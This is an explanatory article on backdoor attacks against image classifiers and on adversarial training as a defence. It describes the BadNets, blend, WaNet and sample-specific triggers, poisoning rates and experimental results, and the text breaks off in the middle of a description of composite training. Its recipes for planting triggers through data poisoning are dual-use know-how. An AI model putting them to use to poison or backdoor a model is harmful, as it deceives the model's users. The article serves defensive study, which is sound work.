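# Adversarial training as a defence against backdoor triggers

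## What is a backdoor, and what does adversarial training do?

A backdoor is a learned association that makes a machine-learning model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering a small part of the model's training data.

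A network that classifies images well will often fail when someone changes an image very slightly in a way chosen to mislead it. Researchers developed adversarial training to address this weakness, rather than backdoors, by training the network on images changed in this way. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that it stops some backdoors but, with unsuitable settings, strengthens others.

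Most of the research is on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, birds and ships.

### How poisoning creates a backdoor

In the classic demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a dataset of 8,612 traffic-sign images from the United States. They copied some of the stop signs, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data. The network trained on this data classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the sticker. When the researchers put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified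 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

On signs without stickers, average accuracy was 90.0% for an honestly trained network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three poisoned ones. A buyer who checked only the average would have had little reason for suspicion, even though accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the network poisoned with the bomb sticker.

The training procedure needs no sabotage for this to work. Write f for the classifier, τ(x) for the image x with the trigger inserted, and y_t for the target class, the class the attacker wants. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives the current form of the definition: the attacker wants f(τ(x)) = y_t on triggered inputs while f(x) stays correct on clean ones. Training looks for parameters that make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far the predictions are from the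 labels. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set it out, the loss on a poisoned dataset is a sum of two parts:

total loss = Σ (clean examples) L(f(x), y) + Σ (poisoned examples) L(f(x̃), ỹ)

Here x̃ is a poisoned image and ỹ the label it carries. The optimiser reduces both parts of the loss, and a large network has enough capacity to fit both. Gu and colleagues saw some of that capacity used for the backdoor in their traffic-sign networks, where certain neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when a sticker was present.

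The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, can be very small. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four of them succeeded almost every time at a rate of 0.5%, or 250 of the 50,000 images. The road-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because it changes labels as well as images. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers only to images that already belong to the target class, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

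### What a trigger can look like

The sticker is a patch trigger. A simple formula describes how it enters an image:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

The original image is x, the trigger pattern is t, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. For a 3 × 3 checkerboard in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image, m is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015, so the patch replaces nine pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

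A patch is easy to spot. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture instead, by blending:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

The blend ratio α sets how visible the pattern t is. With α = 0.1, a pixel value of 200 under a trigger value of 50 becomes 185. One of the patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon, which later papers have kept as a standard trigger. Because success rises with α, the attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, where someone might notice it, and a stronger one during the attack. Against a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 115 blended images were enough for a success rate above 80%.

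Warped triggers distort the image instead of adding a pattern to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, draw random displacements for a coarse 4 × 4 grid of points, interpolate them into a smooth field that covers the image, and shift the pixels of every poisoned image along that same field. People are poor at noticing small geometric distortions. In an inspection test they misjudged 28% of the images for WaNet, against at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10 the backdoored network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and sent 99.55% of warped ones to the target class. Networks given standard training learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which made them easier to detect, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with a randomly altered warp and the correct label. Only the exact field then set off the backdoor. This method assumes that the attacker controls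 the training and not just the data.

Sample-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), Li, Li and colleagues trained one network to hide a short string of text in a picture as faint noise, and another to read the string back. The noise adapts to the picture, so poisoned images share only the hidden string, which the classifier learns to associate with the target class. The attack is aimed at defences that try to reconstruct a single pattern able to push any image into the target class, since there may be no such pattern. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues also count WaNet as sample-specific, although it uses the same warping field for every image, presumably because that field changes each image's pixel values differently.

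### Why a trigger is a shortcut

Neural networks pick up unintended cues even when nobody attacks them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows elsewhere, because grass was a good enough sign of a cow in the training pictures. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Such cues, called shortcut features, predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

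A trigger fits this description, except that someone has put it there on purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats triggers as features that an adversary adds to the data together with a false correlation. A yellow square is unrelated to the meaning of a road sign, but every training image with the square has the same label, so the square predicts that label perfectly on the poisoned data. In a dirty-label attack, it is also the only part of the image that predicts the label, because the rest of the image matches another class. An attacker can also create a trigger without changing the images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a training set in which every photograph taken on a cloudy day has the target label, so cloudy weather becomes the trigger.

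Triggers are also easy to learn. Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss separately for clean and poisoned images. The loss fell faster on poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was close to zero after two passes through the data. For some attacks that work on the network's internal features, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly, but still faster than on clean images. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, which means that training tends to find the simplest feature that predicts the label.

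Several defences exploit how quickly a network learns the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attaches a shallow side branch to the network. The branch learns the trigger first, which lowers the loss on the poisoned images and leaves the main network with almost no training signal to learn it. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) similarly uses a deliberately weak second model for text.

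However, a network may not learn a trigger just because it is easy to learn. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) observes that a network tends to ignore the trigger when the rest of the image is enough to predict the label. If an attacker stamps a patch on clear photographs of birds and leaves the label "bird", the network can learn to recognise the birds and ignore the patch. Clean-label attackers therefore make their poisoned images harder to recognise, so that the trigger helps the network predict the label.

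Ordinary shortcuts are in one way easier to deal with than backdoors. A developer who suspects that a network relies on grass to recognise cows can photograph a cow on a beach, but if they don't know a backdoor's trigger, they don't know what image to make.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimising against a particular model, to make that model make a mistake. Even networks trained on unpoisoned data are vulnerable. The standard treatment is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which also established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the usual way of finding adversarial examples.

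PGD begins with an image x and its correct label y, often from a random starting point close to x. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. In symbols:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The model's parameters are θ, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss increases. The projection Π returns the image to the perturbation budget, the largest change the search may make, whenever a step takes it outside. The procedure is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it is gradient descent on the negative loss.

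Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of changes that the budget allows and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging permitted change δ to each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the loss is small even then. In practice one runs PGD on a batch of training images against the current model, updates the model on the altered images with their original labels, and goes on to the next batch.

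The objective is hard to meet. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2017 paper classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tested. Any protection also covers only changes inside S, so the choice of budget matters a great deal for backdoors.

One kind of budget, called an L∞ budget, limits how much each pixel value may change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, but software usually rescales them to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 means eight of the original steps. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each) may change by that much at once, and the picture still looks the same.

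An L2 budget limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the search can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it across many. With an L2 budget of 128/255, the search could move one value by 128 steps or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each.

A spatial budget limits how far an attack can move an image's pixels. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced attacks that shift pixels along a flow field without changing their colours, so they closely resemble WaNet's triggers. Gao and colleagues measure the spatial budget as the largest difference between any parameter of the geometric transformation and the value that would leave the image unchanged. They tried spatial budgets from 0.025 to 0.1 and L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Numbers for different kinds of budget are not comparable, so a spatial budget of 0.1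 can't be called larger than an L∞ budget of 8/255.

### What the defender has to work with

Some defenders train a model from scratch on data that may be poisoned, such as pictures collected from the web. Li, Koren and colleagues assume that this defender controls the whole training process but does not know whether any examples are poisoned, how many, or which ones. The defender therefore has to run adversarial training on the poisoned data itself. The inner search perturbs the poisoned images along with the clean ones, and in a dirty-label attack the outer step still trains the model to give the poisoned images the attacker's label.

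Others receive a finished model from a contractor or an online repository and want to repair it. They may never see the original training data, and the attacker may have controlled every step of the training. They typically have a clean set, a small collection of trustworthy labelled examples. Most of the repair methods in Wu and colleagues' catalogue of 32 defences start from a suspect model and some clean data. The defender can make adversarial examples against the backdoored model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on them with labels known to be correct. The correct labels help considerably, but a small clean set also makes it easier to damage the model's general accuracy. The repaired model is called the purified model.

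### How to measure success

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Recovered accuracy (R-ACC) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target class is "ship". The tester measures ACC on all 1,000 images without the trigger. For ASR and R-ACC, the tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show ships. The table gives invented results for a backdoored model and two purified versions of it.

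| | Clean images correct | Triggered images called "ship" | Triggered images given their true class | Triggered images given another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 930 of 1,000 (ACC 93%) | 891 of 900 (ASR 99%) | 6 of 900 (R-ACC 0.7%) | 3 |
| Purified model A | 915 of 1,000 (ACC 91.5%) | 18 of 900 (ASR 2%) | 810 of 900 (R-ACC 90%) | 72 |
| Purified model B | 915 of 1,000 (ACC 91.5%) | 18 of 900 (ASR 2%) | 360 of 900 (R-ACC 40%) | 522 |

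Models A and B are equally good if judged only by ACC and ASR. But an attacker can still make model B give a wrong answer more often than not by adding the trigger to an image, though the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer it gives. Such errors may still be dangerous, for example when a car is approaching a stop sign.

The model assigns each triggered image to the target class, its true class or some other class, so R-ACC can never exceed 100% minus ASR and can be much lower. An early-2024 version of *BackdoorBench* sets the defender the goal of raising R-ACC by as much as ASR falls. It calls R-ACC "robust accuracy", which is confusing here because the literature on adversarial examples uses the same term for accuracy under adversarial attack.

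*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) and the overview by Guo and colleagues both define ASR using only images from classes other than the target. If the tester included the 100 ship images, even a perfect classifier would have an ASR of 10%, because it would correctly label them as ships.

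## Does resistance to adversarial examples protect a model from backdoors?

It generally does not, and adversarial training on poisoned data can even make a model easier to backdoor. A model that resists adversarial examples gives correct answers when its input changes slightly, but the attacker chooses what the trigger looks like and can make it a larger change.

### How the two goals differ

A classifier f is robust at an image x with true label y if

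f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S,

where S is the perturbation budget. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, write the backdoor defender's goal as two conditions on the purified model. With τ(x) again standing for the image with the trigger inserted, they are

f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = y.

Robustness covers a vast number of small changes to each image, all within a limit set by the defender. The backdoor conditions concern a single rule τ for altering images, which the defender has never seen and which may change them a great deal.

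Perfect robustness would be enough if τ(x) always lay inside the budget, because the triggered image would then be one of the permitted images x + δ. Most triggers exceed the budget. A checkerboard patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 steps where an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows eight. Even the faint blend in the earlier example changed a pixel value by 15. Perfect robustness is also far from achievable in practice.

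Dirty-label poisoning makes the problem worse, because adversarial training then teaches the model to answer "speed limit" on a stickered stop sign and on every image close to it. If the training works as intended, the backdoor becomes robust to small changes in the image.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether small adversarial changes use the trigger mechanism in backdoored networks. For each network, they averaged the difference between its internal activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images to get a "backdoor direction". They then ran PGD on clean images with a budget of 8/255. When PGD pushed an image into the target class, the activations had moved along the backdoor direction for WaNet and for BPP, another stealthy attack, but mostly not for a BadNets patch. A search limited to small changes can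 therefore find a stealthy trigger's mechanism but miss that of a visible patch.

Some large triggers look natural. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed a network trained on this data towards "cat". Adversarial training on small changes does not cover a hat, and a good classifier ought to respond to objects of that size. Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. Even ImageNet networks trained on unaltered data have something like a backdoor, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make them classify it as "tennis ball".

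### Adversarial training can make a weak attack succeed

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested this by training pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same poisoned data, one with standard training and the other with PGD adversarial training. The data came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The trigger was a sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. Adversarial training used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on the other two.

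Weng and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attack. It was a clean-label attack with a poisoning rate of 5%, so on CIFAR-10 half of the target class had the sticker. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so half of one class is only about 0.05% of the data. They left out the usual step of making the poisoned images harder to recognise because that step could have interfered with the adversarial training.

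| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the models more resistant to adversarial examples, but it also made the sticker far more effective on all three datasets. The ImageNet attack practically failed under standard training, but after adversarial training it worked on about two thirds of the test images. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points.

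Adversarial training also made weaker attacks more effective. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the attack success rate was 15.2% after standard training and 88.9% after adversarial training. The rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8% for a single-pixel trigger, and from 31.4% to 95.1% for a sticker placed in a random corner. In supplementary experiments on CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues saw the same pattern with an L2 budget, with a single-step attack in place of PGD, and with networks that had twice as many filters per layer.

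A mathematical guarantee of robustness did not help either. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take if the input varied anywhere within the budget. For some images, these ranges prove that no permitted change alters the answer. Weng and colleagues' IBP network had such proofs for 84.1% of MNIST test images, yet its ASR was 92.4%, compared with 36.3% for a network with standard training. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 100% with IBP and 81.8% with standard training. The proofs are valid, but they cover only changes within the budget, which was 0.4 on MNIST, and a sticker that turns black pixels white changes them by 1.

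The word "trade-off" may overstate the result. These experiments mainly show that adversarial training strengthens attacks that are otherwise weak. With dirty labels, the sticker already succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet under standard training, so its success rate had little room to rise. ASR can also rise without any gain in robustness. When Weng and colleagues added denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network and kept standard training, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0% but ASR rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. Gao and colleagues later found that the result also depends on the size of the budget and the type of perturbation.

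Weng and colleagues also checked whether existing backdoor defences still worked on an adversarially trained network. One of them, spectral signatures, removes training images that produce unusual activations in the network for their class. On CIFAR-10, 50.1% of the images it removed had the sticker when the poisoning rate was 5%, 10.6% when it was 1% and 5.2% when it was 0.5%. At those rates the sticker was on 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well.

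Neural Cleanse, a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes the network to ignore it, worked better on the adversarially trained network than on one with standard training. Against a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 1.2% in the adversarially trained network and 39.3% in the other. In both of these comparisons, though, the network with standard training had learned from dirty-label poison and the adversarially trained network from clean-label poison, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

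### Why the trigger gains

Weng and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that networks use both robust features, which still predict the label after a small change to the image, and brittle features, which do not. Adversarial training teaches the network to do without brittle features, so it relies more on robust ones. A trigger is robust, and in the poisoned data it appears with a single label.

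Their direct evidence is saliency maps, which show how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel, for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet image. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that a person would recognise, which agrees with earlier research on robust networks. But two images are very little evidence, and the maps do not establish that this change in features caused the higher ASR.

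Weng and colleagues also tested a "channel" trigger, which sets the blue value to zero in a small region and is hard for people to notice. Adversarial training raised its attack success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. This looks like a counterexample to the idea that adversarial training discards non-robust features, because they describe the trigger as based on non-robust, pixel-level features, and discarding those should have made it weaker.

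The explanation still holds if "robust" means large relative to the budget, rather than visible or meaningful to a person. Setting a blue value of 120 to zero changes it by 120 steps, 15 times the budget, so the PGD search could not undo the change, however subtle it looked. But the result is evidence against the part of the explanation that relies on human perception, which the saliency maps were meant to support.

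Clean-label poisoning suggests a second reason, compatible with this one. Such attacks work better when the poisoned images are hard to recognise, and adversarial training makes every training image harder to classify. Weng and colleagues had not made their poisoned images harder to classify, but the defender's adversarial training in effect did this for them. This would explain why so few poisoned images were enough, though they did not test it separately.

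### A toy example

The size of the adversary's budget could determine which features a model still relies on after adversarial training. Suppose, for example, that an input has just two features. The natural feature is +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The trigger feature is 1 on poisoned inputs and 0 on all others, and every poisoned input has the target label. The adversary can shift each feature up or down by at most the budget.

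| Budget | Natural feature in the two classes | Trigger feature, clean and poisoned | What the classifier can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 to −0.05, and 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.05, and 0.95 to 1.05 | Both features |
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.1, and −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.2, and 0.8 to 1.2 | Only the trigger |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 0.4, and −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1.5 | Neither feature |

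With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can set the natural feature to zero in both classes, so it no longer distinguishes them. The trigger feature still separates clean from poisoned inputs, because any value above 0.5 must come from a poisoned input. A classifier can then reduce its worst-case loss only by using the trigger. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can give clean and poisoned inputs the same trigger value, 0.5, and the backdoor disappears. But the natural feature was already useless at 0.2, so this classifier can't do its task either.

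A feature with two possible values survives if the budget is less than half the distance between them. The limit is therefore 0.1 for the natural feature and 0.5 for the trigger. A budget between these limits favours the attacker because only the trigger survives.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, ran a real experiment that resembles this one. They added a pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

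x̃ = x + βv(y)

The pattern v(y) consists of the values +1 and −1, and β sets its strength. Wherever the scaled patterns of two classes differ, they differ by 2β, so the toy rule would put the limit at a budget of β, which is about where it was. Adversarially trained networks ignored the pattern when β was smaller than the budget, and they were about as accurate as on the original images. When β was larger, the networks used the pattern and ignored the photograph, so clean accuracy reached 100%.

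That experiment used single-step adversarial training and put a pattern on every image, not just a few percent of them. The switch was also less complete with PGD training, where a network used both the pattern and the photograph at β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255.

Real thresholds need not follow the toy rule. Under that rule, a patch that turns black pixels white should survive any budget below about 127/255. Gao and colleagues saw a patch trigger fail at around 16/255, whereas Weng and colleagues, using ten times as much poison, still measured an ASR of 100% at that budget. A real trigger competes with thousands of overlapping features, and its frequency in the training data matters as well as its size.

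### A backdoor-like flaw without an attacker

PGD is slow because it computes a new gradient at every step. Fast adversarial training saves time by taking one large step instead, usually with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works well for a while and then, in many runs, suddenly fails. In one run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. The network still withstood FGSM, the attack used in training, so the training loop did not reveal the failure. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

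Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the collapsed network in effect has a backdoor, although nobody poisoned its data. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. On their account, each class's perturbations come to share a faint pattern, and the network learns to predict the class from it. Because these patterns lead to the true class, rather than to one target class as an ordinary trigger does, the network appears to resist the attack.

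One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 80.8% of clean images, 76.6% of FGSM images and no PGD images. To test for the patterns, they kept a running average of each class's perturbations and added a loss term that penalised similarity between a perturbation and its class average. With this term, neither of the two fast training methods they tried collapsed, and final accuracy under PGD in the same CIFAR-10 setting was 34.0%.

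This supports their account but does not prove it, since a term that makes perturbations more varied could prevent the collapse for other reasons. They leave extracting the patterns, and using them to cause a collapse on purpose, to future work. Their accuracy figures are also ambiguous. If the network predicts the label from the perturbation, it should be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. This was true on the training data, but in the evaluation results only one of eight collapsed networks was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, and that network was even more accurate on images with random starting noise.

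Pan explains the same collapse without any trigger. The training loss varies by no more than 7.5% between a running average of the network's weights, which stays robust, and the collapsed weights, while accuracy under PGD falls by 69–77%. The weights can therefore drift away from the robust solution without the loss pushing them back. In Pan's view, FGSM then stops having any effect, and the network trains on practically clean images. The network's poor performance on FGSM images in the evaluation fits this explanation somewhat better than a learned trigger does. Both accounts may be partly right, since Pan describes where the weights go and Zhao and colleagues describe what the network does once they are there.

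Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had already tied the collapse to shortcut features. With budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, fast adversarial training was stable on the original CIFAR-10 images. When they added class patterns with a strength close to the budget, training collapsed, and the network lost what it had learned from the photographs and relied on the patterns alone. They attribute this to an increase in curvature, as the network becomes more non-linear to combine the easy patterns with the harder features of the photographs. FGSM then fails because its single step assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the image. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, which limits the curvature. By the end of training, the collapsed network's curvature was 100 times that of the PGD-trained one.

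Some backdoor repairs helped, as they should if the flaw resembles a backdoor. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images restored collapsed networks, but they tended to collapse again. Zhao and colleagues had more lasting success by penalising weights far from their layer's average, which kept all three of their runs stable.

They also added that penalty to otherwise standard training on deliberately tampered data, in which every image had a faint pattern assigned to its class. For patterns of strength 6/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 10.1% to 86.5%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training. Adversarial training can thus stop a network from relying on a planted pattern, at least when the pattern is this faint.

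## Can adversarial training on poisoned data keep the trigger from being learned?

Adversarial training can stop a network from learning a trigger if its changes to the training images destroy the trigger. Moving pixels slightly destroys a small patch but does little to most patterns that cover the whole image. Changing pixel values slightly works against most whole-image patterns but not against patches. The defender does not know which kind of trigger the attacker has used. Training with both kinds of change at once stopped most of the attacks tested on CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 13 points.

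### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training strengthens backdoors, but they tested mostly sticker triggers and L∞ budgets. Gao and colleagues suspected that these settings explained the result, so they ran a wider set of experiments, published as a preprint in 2022 and in extended form in 2023. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with six attacks and adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each poisoned dataset, using L∞, L2 or spatial perturbations.

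Three of the attacks used patches. BadNets used a 3 × 3 checkerboard, the label-consistent attack put a small pattern in all four corners, and the Trojan attack used a patch computed from a trained network's neurons. The other three changed the whole image. The blend attack mixed in a Hello Kitty image with α = 0.1, WaNet warped the image, and SIN added a faint sine wave to the pixel values. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% for BadNets and the label-consistent attack to 5% for the blend attack and WaNet.

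| Attack | L∞ training | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | ASR 100% at 12/255 (ACC about 80%), near 0% at 16/255 (ACC about 70%) | ASR near 0% at 0.025 (ACC about 85%) |
| Hello Kitty blend | ASR below 5% at 4/255 (ACC about 87%) | Fails even at 0.1 |
| SIN | ASR near 0% at 12/255 (ACC about 78%) | Fails |
| WaNet | Works | Works |

With L∞ adversarial training, the attack success rate (ASR) of the BadNets patch rose with the budget up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues would have predicted, and fell only near 16/255. By then, the network had lost about a quarter of the roughly 95% clean accuracy it reached with standard training. Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because they do not account for the effect of the budget. That criticism is fair, but a defender using the customary budget of 8/255 would still have strengthened the backdoor.

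Spatial training with the smallest budget tested, 0.025, almost completely blocked the same patch. It also worked against the label-consistent and Trojan patches. L2 training had much the same effect as L∞ training on the Hello Kitty blend, where a budget of 128/255 brought ASR close to zero. Gao and colleagues found the same difference between patches and whole-image triggers on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes from ImageNet.

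### Why moving pixels destroys a patch

Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial changes distort the patch so badly that the network can't learn it. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Image software commonly numbers positions across a picture from −1 to 1. If the spatial budget uses that scale, a budget of 0.025 lets a pixel in a 32-pixel-wide image move by about 0.4 of a pixel. Each pixel's new value is then 60% its old value and 40% its neighbour's.

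In a checkerboard patch, every black pixel (0) has white neighbours (255). After a sideways shift of 0.4 pixels, black becomes 102 and white becomes 153, so the contrast falls from 255 to 51. An additional vertical shift of 0.4 pixels reduces it to about 10, leaving the inside of the patch almost uniformly grey. An L∞ search with a budget of 8/255 could only reduce the contrast to 239. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the same shifts change the rest of the picture much less.

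The Hello Kitty cartoon consists of large shapes, which survive a shift of a pixel or two. But blending it at α = 0.1 changes each pixel value by at most about 25 steps, and an L∞ search can counteract all of these changes at once. WaNet's trigger shifts pixels slightly, so spatial training can disrupt it. Gao and colleagues point out that WaNet was designed to escape notice but proved fragile.

The search for adversarial perturbations can disrupt a trigger without being given it, because once a network starts to rely on a patch, damaging the patch is an effective way to raise the loss on poisoned images. Without its trigger, a dirty-label image is just a mislabelled photograph, and a network can tolerate a few hundred of those among 50,000 images.

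If this account is right, the defence should weaken as the poisoning rate rises, because more training examples keep some trace of the trigger. Gao and colleagues found this for patches. Spatial budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 were enough against clean-label attacks at the rates they tried, but dirty-label attacks required 0.075 in most cases, and even that failed when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data. Patch size mattered less, since a budget of 0.05 greatly reduced ASR for checkerboards from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels. For the blend, L∞ training at 8/255 almost removed the backdoor up to α = 0.15 and weakened it at 0.2.

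Another group later found much the same for L∞ training. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) tested it with a budget of 8/255 against seven attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets, Trojan and clean-label patches and a stripe trigger that varies between images all kept an ASR above 99%. The Hello Kitty blend fell to 3.4%, WaNet to 3.6% and a sample-specific noise trigger to 7.6%. Results were similar on German traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with ASRs of at most 13.7% for whole-image triggers and at least 69.6% for the other four attacks. So L∞ training can stop whole-image triggers even when the attacker has poisoned a tenth of the data. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test spatial training, and the evidence for it still comes mainly from Gao and colleagues' own experiments.

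L∞ adversarial training does not stop every subtle trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Grond, an attack whose trigger is a special type of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made three networks much more resistant to PGD but did not lower Grond's attack success rate.

### Would random changes do as well?

Gao and colleagues tested whether random changes could replace the slow search for the worst change, since random changes take almost no computation. A fair comparison needs models with the same clean accuracy, because a larger random change can make up for its lack of direction.

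Against the Hello Kitty blend, the attack success rate was below 5% with L∞ adversarial training at 4/255 and 31.0% with random noise at 16/255. Clean accuracy was about 87% in both cases. For the BadNets patch, Gao and colleagues report in their 2022 preprint that the attack success rate was 3.0% with spatial adversarial training and 45.0% with random movements. Clean accuracy was 84.2% with spatial adversarial training and 83.7% with random movements.

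The search for the worst case therefore contributes to the defence, but random movements also help. A stronger setting of the random movements reduced the patch's ASR to 9.9% with an ACC of 80.5%, which might be acceptable to someone who lacks the computing power for the search.

### Composite adversarial training

A defender who does not know the trigger can apply both kinds of perturbation to every image, which Gao and colleagues call composite adversarial training. They also mix some random change into each perturbation, because a slightly weaker adversary reduces clean accuracy less. The parameter β sets the adversarial share of the mixture.

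1. Find the movement of pixels w* that raises the loss most within the spatial budget. Mix it with a random movement τ from the same budget:

   w̃ = βw* + (1 − β)τ

   Apply w̃ to the image x to obtain a distorted image x′.

2. Run an L∞ search on x′ to find the most damaging change u to its pixel values. Mix it with random noise v of the same maximum size:

   x″ = x′ + βu + (1 − β)v

3. Update the network on x″ with the label from the dataset.

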